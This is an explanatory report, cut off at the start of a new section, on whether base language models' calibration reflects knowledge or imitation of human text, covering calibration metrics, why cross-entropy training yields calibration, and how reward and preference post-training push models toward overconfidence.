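# Does the calibration of base language models reflect knowledge or imitation of human uncertainty?

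## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A language model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance of being right are right. Models trained only to predict text, not to estimate their own accuracy, often come close to this on factual questions. Researchers disagree about what this shows. It may show that the model has information about the world, and perhaps about the limits of that information. It may also be a by-product of imitating people, who mostly agree on easy questions, give varied answers to hard ones, and tend to hedge when they are unsure.

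### Base models and their probabilities

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each probability is an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the last step of the computation. The network produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. If token k has the logit xₖ, its probability is

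pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T).

T is the temperature, which the user sets. At T = 1, the usual value in training, the output is the distribution the model learned. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a higher one spreads it more evenly, so a claim about a model's calibration is always relative to a temperature. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats.

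In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network predicts each next token in a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to give more probability to the token that actually came next. A model that has gone through only this stage is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction demands a lot of a model, which needs, for example, the procedure for long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28.

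Most people only use post-trained models, which are base models that developers have trained further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the main methods: supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The rewards may come from human ratings or automatic checks, for instance on mathematics and code.

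Base models and instruction-tuned models respond differently to questions and instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, compares a small base model with an instruction-tuned one, and the base model treats an instruction as text to complete. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and then explain the mistakes, so a base model given "Question" and "Answer" may reasonably continue with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong. They conclude that correct reasoning in a base model is incidental to what it was optimised for, and that findings about base models need not hold for post-trained ones.

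Their criticism is aimed at research on reasoning, but the same worry applies to confidence. A base model may put little probability on the right answer because it lacks information about the answer, or because it is uncertain what sort of document this is. Experimenters reduce the second problem by putting a few solved questions before the real one, which makes a sincere answer the most likely continuation. A test with such examples is called "few-shot", and one without them is called "zero-shot".

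### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, the answers it gives with confidence p are right with frequency p. With a finite set of answers, researchers group them into bins by confidence and compute the average confidence and the fraction right in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the fraction right against the average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

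Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal. To compute it, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten bins with equally many predictions in each, while other researchers use bins of equal width and weight each by the number of answers it holds.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

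AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is called discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose a model answers ten trivia questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.8, and four of them are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.4, and two of them are right. In both bins the confidence equals the fraction of right answers, so the ECE is zero. The squared errors sum to 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 in the 0.8 bin and 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16 = 1.20 in the 0.4 bin, so the Brier score is 2.00 / 10 = 0.20. For AUROC, pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The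 right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

Now keep the ten answers and change only the confidences:

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to five, 0.4 to five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 to all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
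| 0.95 to five, 0.85 to five | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The model in the middle row gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) proves that such a model is always perfectly calibrated, because all its answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy by construction. The confidence values in the bottom row are far too high, but they rank the answers exactly as well as the calibrated numbers do.

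How much discrimination a model needs depends on its use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71, the same as in the example above. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers too. In the studies the paper reviewed, AUROC for factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. The models named as examples, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, are post-trained.

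Comparing figures between papers takes some care. Matta and colleagues stress that calibration is a property of a model on a particular set of questions. Good calibration on the whole set can also hide bad calibration on part of it. In the ten-answer example, the four wrong answers alone have an average confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of zero. AUROC depends on how researchers decide which answers count as right. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, graded free-text answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, a post-trained model, by their overlap with a reference answer. One confidence measure looked worse than the others when the overlap required for a right answer was below 0.2, and best when it was above 0.8.

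Researchers use "calibration" in different ways. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses it to mean ranking right answers above wrong ones, which this report calls discrimination.

### Answer probability, P(True) and stated confidence

All these metrics take a confidence as input, and there are several ways to get one from a model. These methods can give different values, and much confusion in this literature comes from treating a result about one method as a result about another. Keeling and Street illustrate the methods with one trivia question, "Who directed the film *Fight Club*?"

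The answer probability is the probability that the model gives to "David Fincher" as the answer. A researcher with access to the token probabilities can calculate it by multiplying the probability of "David" after the question by the probability of "Fincher" after "David". Another way to estimate it is to ask the model the question many times and count the answers. If 40 of 100 sampled answers are "David Fincher", the answer probability is about 40%.

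Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording, so "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher" split the probability of the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) avoid this by sampling many answers and grouping those with the same meaning. They take the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence, and calibration measured this way is called semantic calibration.

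P(True) is the probability that the model gives to a proposed answer being correct. The researcher writes out the question and the answer "David Fincher", asks the model whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probability of the token for "true". That probability might be 75% even if the model produces Fincher in only 40% of samples. These figures are consistent because recognising a name is a different task from producing it.

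Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when asked how sure it is, or conveys by hedging, as in "75%" or "I'm fairly certain". The model generates these words as it does any other text. It could give the string "75%" a probability of one half and "90%" most of the rest, so the answer in a single reply would depend partly on chance. This is one of Keeling and Street's reasons for doubting that such reports directly reveal an inner degree of confidence.

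Matta and colleagues measured all three on 1,500 short factual questions with one post-trained model, a version of Qwen trained to reason at length before answering. Agreement among 16 sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.825. P(True) and stated confidence both scored below 0.6, because both were close to certainty for nearly all the model's answers. The sampled answers show that the model has information about which of its answers are right, but someone who saw only its stated confidence would conclude that it had almost none.

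### The findings of 2022

The modern debate starts with Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who tested four of its base models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They began with multiple-choice questions from large public collections. A typical prompt consists of the question "Who was the first president of the United States?", the options Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson, labeled A to C, and then "Answer:". The probability the model assigns to each letter is taken as its probability for that answer.

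The largest model was well calibrated in this format, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions somewhat adversarial to language models. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples. The format mattered a good deal. With letters, each option is a single token, and all the options appear before the model answers. Calibration was poorer when the model had to write out the chosen option in full. Across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection, the researchers found no noticeable correlation between the model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task.

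They then took the correct option and one random wrong option from each question and asked separately whether each was true or false. The 52-billion-parameter model was again well calibrated, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

In the harder test, the researchers sampled the model's answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, missing-word puzzles, school mathematics problems and programming tasks, then asked the model whether each answer was true. P(True) is the probability it assigned to "True". Zero-shot, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, though the examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the gap widened with model size. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them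 also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

Models of every size were better at identifying correct answers when the answers came from smaller models than when they came from the models themselves. This is roughly as expected, since a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

Later work extended the result for base models to open-ended questions. Nakkiran and colleagues tested model families from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found base models reliably calibrated in the semantic sense when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first. Stated confidence has been less well calibrated. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current commercial models, which are post-trained, overstate their confidence on average.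 They were most overconfident on hard tasks and showed some underconfidence on the easiest.

### Knowledge or imitation?

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", by Kadavath and colleagues, qualifies the claim in its title. Its list of limitations describes pre-training as a form of human imitation and says that the analysis "does not differentiate between 'the truth' and 'what humans say'". The paper also describes its true/false test as a question about the world, judged by accepted truth "according to humans". The model had no explicit means of telling its own sampled answer from one that somebody else had supplied. To measure the model's self-knowledge more directly, Kadavath and colleagues trained a separate predictor, P(IK), for "probability that I know", which estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly.

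"Knowledge" can mean two things in this dispute. The first is information about the world. A model has this if its probabilities depend on which answer is true, in which case they should favour the truth even on questions that most people get wrong. The second is self-knowledge, which is information the model has about its own chance of being right, beyond how hard the question is for people or models in general. A model with self-knowledge should predict its own mistakes better than it predicts those of an equally capable model trained on other text.

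Neither sense requires a mind. Keeling and Street ask whether language models literally have degrees of belief, and find it plausible but unproven. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Smolin and Wilder infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, treat it as a degree of belief, and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, its predictions are useful. Such a result shows that a model's outputs are consistent with one another, but it doesn't show where the belief came from, since a belief copied from human text could be just as stable as one that tracks the facts.

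"Imitation" can also mean two things. Answer imitation means giving each answer the probability with which human writers would give it, whether or not the answer is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses the shape of the Earth as an example. If a tenth of people say that it is flat, a model that reproduces the distribution of opinion will say so in a tenth of its replies, whatever the scientific evidence in its training text. If models imitate answers in this way, their calibration should fail where popular belief differs from the truth. Imitation of confidence language means using words such as "I'm sure" and "probably", or figures such as 90%, as people do in similar passages. If a model does this, its stated confidence should not change when its own accuracy on a kind of question rises or falls.

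A model's calibration can reflect both knowledge and imitation. Its answer probabilities might carry real information about the world while its stated confidence imitates the way people talk, so applying just one of these explanations to the whole model would probably be a mistake.

A good reliability diagram is compatible with all four. On most trivia questions, nearly every text that gives an answer gives the true one, so a model that is calibrated about what a writer will put is also calibrated about the facts. Checking its answers against an answer key can't distinguish the two kinds of calibration. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) similarly noted that a model's stated confidence could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual", without the model sharing that person's beliefs.

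Good calibration and a good AUROC together still do not establish self-knowledge. A model might answer nine of ten questions about capital cities correctly and three of ten about the birth dates of minor politicians, giving a confidence of 0.9 to every answer about capitals and 0.3 to every answer about birth dates. Its ECE would be zero and its AUROC would be 0.81, near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature. But it would have no information about which capital it got wrong or which three dates it got right.

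## Why does predicting text produce calibration, and why does later training damage it?

The calibration that Kadavath and colleagues measured in base models must come from the way pre-training scores predictions, because pre-training never compares a model's confidence with an answer key, and most of the text contains no questions and answers. Post-training often scores the model's output differently, and this seems to cause much of the damage to calibration.

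### What cross-entropy loss rewards

At each position in a training text, the model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0.105 nats if that probability was 0.9, 0.693 if it was 0.5, and 4.605 if it was 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over all positions, which is called the cross-entropy loss.

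Suppose that something happens with frequency p and the model gives it the probability q. The expected loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of the expected log loss, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only where q = p, so the model does best on average by giving the true frequency. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". The Brier score is also proper, but plain accuracy is not.

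Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a set of questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time. If we score only whether the top answer is right, the expected loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696 nats. This is slightly worse than the 0.693 it would get with a probability of 50%, even though the top answer is right more often than not. Lowering the confidence to 60% on all of these questions would reduce the loss to about 0.673, and the model would need no new facts to do this.

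Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a short version of the argument for whole texts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider all the texts to which a base model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply the probabilities of those texts by a factor s, and then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is the share of the model's own output that falls in this set minus the share of the training text that does. If the shares differ, some other value of s lowers the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to learn such a simple rescaling should therefore end up with a small difference between the shares.

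Kalai and colleagues point out that this is a weak form of calibration. It concerns a single threshold, whereas ECE covers all confidence levels. A model that gave every string the same probability would satisfy it without learning anything about language. They compare it to requiring that a weather forecaster's average forecast match the average frequency of rain.

### From tokens to meanings

On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token, so the loss applies directly to the answer's probability. Calibration on open questions is harder to explain, because the probability of one answer is split among wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues try to explain why base models are calibrated on these questions too.

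Their theory works for any rule that sorts responses into groups, by meaning or otherwise. The model's confidence is the probability of the largest group.

Nakkiran and colleagues consider adjustments that assign a constant to each confidence level. Whenever the largest group of responses has 70% of the probability, the adjustment multiplies the probability of every response in that group by the constant for 70%, then rescales. They call a model locally loss-optimal if no such adjustment would lower its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when it is locally loss-optimal on that set, and that a model close to one condition is close to the other. In the example above, multiplying the largest group by 0.643 and rescaling turns 70% into 60%. The different wordings inside the group keep their relative probabilities, so the loss on the full text falls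 by the same 0.023 nats as the loss on the two-way outcome.

The theorem doesn't prove that training produces such a model, so Nakkiran and colleagues also assume that if a network could easily learn an adjustment that lowers the loss, it will already have learned it during pre-training. They state this assumption informally and describe it as probably an old idea. The best support they can cite is an earlier theorem about neural networks in general. It shows that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves nothing to gain from those adjustments, though a real training run may not reach that minimum.

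So calibration should appear wherever these adjustments are easy to learn. But a language model can only adjust its responses one token at a time. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and, across all wordings, answers "Canberra" with 70% probability and "Sydney" with 30%, and Canberra should be at 60%. If the first token is "Canberra", its probability should fall. If the first token is "It", the response could still give either answer, so the probability of "It" should stay the same and the reduction should happen at a later token. To make the right adjustment at each token, the network needs to keep estimating which answer the response will give.

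Let a be a token's original probability, and let g be the estimated probability that a response continuing with that token ends up in the Canberra group. The new probability is proportional to a × (1 − 0.357g). The factor in parentheses is 0.643 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0.75 for "It". Since the average factor over all first tokens is also 0.75, rescaling leaves the probability of "It" unchanged, while "Canberra" loses a seventh of its probability and "Sydney" gains a third. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in general, a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities from the original ones and the values of g, so a network with access to g could represent the adjustment compactly. Whether training would find it easily is again a conjecture.

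According to the theory, a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over meanings. It doesn't have to predict which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues call this overall claim a heuristic and rely on experiments to support it.

### The experiments

They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-style mathematics). Each prompt contained five solved examples, written in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or chain-of-thought, which gives the reasoning before the answer. They used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and sampled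 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1. For the non-mathematical questions, another language model extracted a short answer from each response and judged which answers meant the same.

Across more than 650 evaluations, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered immediately. Their calibration was similar whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence. This fits the theory, in which wording should not matter as long as the model can predict the meaning of its answer. The instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence.

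Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They sampled answers to GSM8K problems from five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in each of the three styles. For each model and style, they trained a small adapter, a set of added parameters that changes the model's behaviour while the original network stays fixed. They trained each adapter to give the model's final answers immediately after the question, with the same frequencies as in the samples. For chain-of-thought, this meant giving the answers the reasoning would have produced, without the reasoning. They then measured how far the adapter's answer distribution was from the model's own on 2,000 problems not used in training.

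The base model was well calibrated where the adapter came close. It was poorly calibrated where the adapters failed most clearly, on the chain-of-thought responses and the smallest model's full-sentence answers. This is good evidence, but there are only 15 combinations, all from one model family and one dataset, and much of the pattern comes from the contrast between chain-of-thought and immediate answers. The adapter also shows only that the information is easy to extract with some extra training, not that the network used it during pre-training to correct its probabilities.

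The theory also offers an explanation for why some image classifiers are badly overconfident, even though they train on a similar loss. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is because classifier developers care about the error rate and often keep training after the loss on new images has started to rise, whereas language model developers watch the loss on text outside the training set and stop before it rises.

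### Does calibration improve with size?

In the multiple-choice tests that Kadavath and colleagues ran in 2022, larger base models were usually better calibrated. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reported the same pattern for pre-training, and found that calibration also improved as training went on. Nakkiran and colleagues, however, used accuracy as a stand-in for scale and found no correlation between a base model's capability and the calibration of its immediate answers. Even models with under a billion parameters were remarkably well calibrated.

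The earlier results used the probability of a letter or other single token, while the later one used agreement in meaning between free-text answers, so part of the improvement with size may be improvement at handling the format. A small model that has trouble linking "(B)" to the second option will give poor letter probabilities even if it would spread its free-text answers sensibly. There is some evidence that the format is hard. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even their largest base model chose that option too rarely.

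*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) also supports this. Under the benchmark's chosen prompt, base models put only about 24% of their probability on the letters A to D on average, compared with 99% for instruction-tuned models. A plainer prompt without instructions raised the base models' figure to 59%. One Gemma 3 base model put so little probability on the letters that the researchers had to exclude it. In the paper's example, a Mistral base model's calibration improved considerably when the researchers considered only the relative probabilities of the four letters.

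If this explanation is right, calibration is one of the easier parts of the loss to get right. Learning more facts takes a larger model or more text, but even a small model can learn the correction that matches its confidence to the facts it has.

### What a base model is calibrated to

The mechanism Nakkiran and colleagues propose for calibration requires a base model to have implicit access to the distribution of its own answers before it writes any of them. This is information about the model itself that the training text doesn't state, but it is a limited form of self-knowledge. The researchers can check for it without knowing any correct answers, because it concerns what the model will say, not whether it will be right. A model could meet this condition and still have no information about its own errors beyond the general difficulty of the question. The model at the end of the previous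 section, which gives 0.9 for every capital city and 0.3 for every obscure birth date, would meet it.

The link between a model's answer and the probability that it is right comes from the training text. The theory defines the correct answer as whatever the text contains, so it guarantees calibration to the text, not to the world. If writers repeat a mistake, a model with the lowest possible loss repeats it with the same frequency. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, because its questions are not a fair sample of the text. But Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration on TruthfulQA when they gave their base models the answer options, which suggests that models are sometimes well calibrated where the theory doesn't guarantee it.

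Even where text and truth agree, the theory strictly covers only the distribution on which the model trained, and no base model trains only on trivia questions. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model trained on a large and varied body of text behaves as if it had trained on each kind of question. More precisely, a model should be calibrated on each of two kinds of questions if it can easily tell them apart. This argument gives no reason to expect calibration on a subset that the model can't recognise, such as questions that a researcher picked because the model gets them wrong.

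A calibrated base model can still be inaccurate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that calibrated models must produce some falsehoods even if the training text contains none. The result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be inferred from patterns in the text. The error rate on such facts must be at least about the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is calibrated, but it will name a wrong date 364 times out of 365. It still names a date because its training text usually has one in that position.

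### Why rewards push confidence up

Post-training often replaces cross-entropy with a reward for good responses. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as when a program checks the solution to a math problem. Suppose a model can't tell apart the questions in a group, each question has two possible answers, and the first answer is right for 60% of them. The table compares the two objectives at different probabilities the model could assign to the first answer.

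| Probability of the first answer | Expected cross-entropy loss (lower is better) | Expected reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.696 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.58 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.60 |

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probability for each answer matches that answer's true frequency. When later training rewards correct answers, the expected reward is highest if the model always gives the answer most likely to be right. A model that has learned to maximise this reward will put all its probability on that answer even when it is uncertain, so the probability will no longer show how likely the answer is to be right.

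Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue formally in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, without a term in the objective that rewards variety, the best policy puts all its probability on one correct response. This is slightly too strong, since any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward, but every optimal policy gives wrong responses zero probability. They then trained Qwen3-8B, which was already post-trained, with a common method that samples a group of responses to each problem and compares their rewards. On competition mathematics, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counted only where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already far too confident before this training, so the experiment shows overconfidence getting worse but can't show how it started.

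The same training method can leave confident errors uncorrected. It scores each response by its reward minus the average reward of the group. If a model is so sure of a wrong answer that every response in the group contains it, all the rewards are equal, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) says more generally that with a reward for correctness alone, "nothing in the objective pushes a confident error down".

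Training on human preferences sharpens probabilities by another route. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to earn a high reward r without moving too far from its starting point. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) writes the objective as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The best policy under this objective gives a response y the probability

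π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀ is the distribution before this stage. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what this does to a divided vote. If 80% of raters prefer one response and 20% the other, the standard reward model sets the difference in reward at ln 4. Developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the odds between the two responses are multiplied by 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the favoured response gets 99.9999% of the probability if the two started level. Had the original model favoured the other response by nine to one, the result would still be above 99.99%.

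Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, has the same optimum. A real training run may stop well short of it, but training still moves the model's probabilities towards reflecting how strongly raters preferred a kind of response. That preference has no particular connection to how often the response is true.

Slocum and colleagues also tested their explanation by splitting the divergence into two terms, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that keeps its output varied, and giving the second more weight. An already instruction-tuned Mistral model trained this way was less overconfident on multiple-choice questions than one trained with ordinary DPO. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models because the experiment changed the suspected cause directly.

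The tests developers choose probably add to the effect. Most of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who select models by these scores will favor models that guess, whatever the training objective.

### Models before and after post-training

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which shows reliability diagrams for the model before and after post-training. Both use the same subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and treat the probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's confidence. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, but the post-trained model's clearly depart from it. On the multiple-choice exams in the same report, the two versions were equally accurate on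 average, so the post-trained model seems to have kept its information while its probabilities stopped matching it.

Others have since found the same pattern in open models. *DiCal* (2026) shows that the Llama-3.1-8B base model is well calibrated on MMLU, while several post-trained versions are overconfident. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 models and found that the base model was well calibrated on each wording of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and ECE by 13.1%. Adding the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, brought the total increase in ECE to 15.8%.

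These comparisons don't show which stage of post-training is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues predicted from their theory that supervised fine-tuning should do less harm than preference training, because it still uses cross-entropy. They checked this with the base model Mistral-7B, a version of it after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and a version after supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were both better.

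Some results conflict with this account. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* found nearly the reverse, with instruction tuning damaging calibration significantly and subsequent RLHF doing little further damage. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) measured agreement among ten sampled answers to trivia questions, and found worse calibration after supervised fine-tuning alone and after reinforcement learning alone. One model trained only with reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.156, 0.042 higher than its non-reasoning version. A model trained with both methods in sequence was slightly better calibrated than its non-reasoning version, with an ECE of 0.120 against 0.146.

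Some of this conflict may come from treating all supervised fine-tuning alike. Cross-entropy calibrates a model to its training text, and a few thousand demonstrations of how an assistant should reply are much narrower than the pre-training text. If training continues until the model has nearly memorised them, its loss on new text rises and the argument for calibration no longer applies. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* supports this reading, since it found more damage with longer fine-tuning and with synthetic data that lacked variety, and less when only a small adapter was trained. The objective matters, but a proper loss does not preserve calibration if the data are too narrow or training goes on too long.

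### Repairing calibration with temperature

Kadavath and colleagues had looked briefly at this damage in 2022. They found that an RLHF model trained from one of their base models gave probabilities that were far too extreme. They then raised the temperature to 2.5, which with two options turns a probability of 99% into about 86%. The same temperature largely repaired calibration on three evaluations.

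Changing the temperature can't add information. With two options, it preserves the order of all the confidence values, so AUROC doesn't change. If changing the temperature alone was enough to restore calibration, the RLHF model must still have held most of the information in the base model's probabilities, on an exaggerated scale. The formula for preference training makes this plausible, because raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them is equivalent to lowering the temperature. Methods that recover a base model's confidence from its post-trained version depend on some of this information surviving.

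Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment, and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature could not fix. Later evidence suggests that this has happened in some models. Müller and colleagues compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers on multiple-choice questions. Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single letter for almost every question. They argue that the differences between these models' logits are so large that they are mostly noise, and that no temperature could recover a useful confidence from them. They gave this argument as a reason for not testing whether adjusting the temperature would help.

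The Mistral models largely avoided the collapse. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early and showed the same collapse, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their reasoning and were often calibrated at least as well as base models. The collapse correlates more closely with which company made the model than with the model's size or architecture, which suggests that details of training determine whether it occurs. The companies haven't published those details, so outsiders can't tell which ones matter.

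Raising the temperature also works badly for longer text, even though it can repair calibration when the answer is a single letter. Slocum and colleagues show short stories written by a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4, and some of the stories turn into fragments of code and invented words. The higher temperature makes each token slightly more likely to be a bad one, and over a long passage these chances add up.

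### Chain-of-thought and long answers

Chain-of-thought can break calibration without any post-training. A base model that must answer a mathematics problem immediately can predict the spread of its answers. If it first writes out ten steps of reasoning, it usually can't predict the result before the reasoning is done, and the condition in the theory fails. Nakkiran and colleagues note that chain-of-thought is useful for the same reason, since it leads the model to an answer it could not have given immediately.

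The base models in their experiments became underconfident. For example, a model might solve each problem correctly in 35 of 50 attempts and make scattered mistakes in the others. Its largest group of matching answers holds 70% of the samples, so its confidence is 70%, but that group is correct on nearly every problem, so its accuracy is close to 100%. Instruction-tuned models using chain-of-thought were also underconfident on the easy GSM8K problems, but overconfident on the harder competition problems. Base models that answered the same mathematics problems immediately were well calibrated, so the subject itself did not cause the miscalibration.

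A model that is well calibrated at each step of human-written text may still be poorly calibrated over a long passage of its own. During pre-training, it predicts each token after text that a person wrote, but when it generates, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's uncertainty about its own output with its loss on real text, which should be equal in a calibrated model. It cites earlier work in which the two matched for the first tokens, but the uncertainty per token then grew as the generated text got longer.

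The main experiment of Müller and colleagues suggests that post-trained models can be well calibrated on long answers, where this account predicts the worst calibration. They collected 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Average lengths ranged from a few hundred tokens to several thousand on the hardest questions. They measured confidence in each response as the share of the other nine responses to the same prompt that reached the same conclusion. This measure was well calibrated across models and datasets. P(True), stated confidence and a method based on multiplying token probabilities were close to useless for most of the models.

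The result doesn't contradict the theory, which gives conditions under which calibration should appear but leaves open whether it can appear without them. It does conflict with the simpler claim that post-training and chain-of-thought ruin semantic calibration. Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Nakkiran and colleagues scored only the most common answer to each open question. Müller and colleagues scored every response, and on multiple-choice questions they had the models judge each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect. Three of the four are always wrong, and many of those are easy to reject, so many judgments will be unanimous and correct. Müller and colleagues also report ECE and full calibration plots, but their main summary measure is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. This can be close to 1 even for a model that is overconfident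 at every confidence level, as long as accuracy rises steadily with confidence.

Müller and colleagues left base models out of this experiment because those models followed the instructions too poorly to produce usable long answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether the agreement among samples is left over from pre-training or produced separately by post-training and reasoning. If a model's reasoning errors vary from sample to sample, its answers will tend to differ on hard problems whatever its training objective, and that alone could make agreement roughly match accuracy. The match would fail where a model makes the same mistake every time, which Müller and colleagues list among the limits of the method.

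## Do the probabilities track the truth or what people write?

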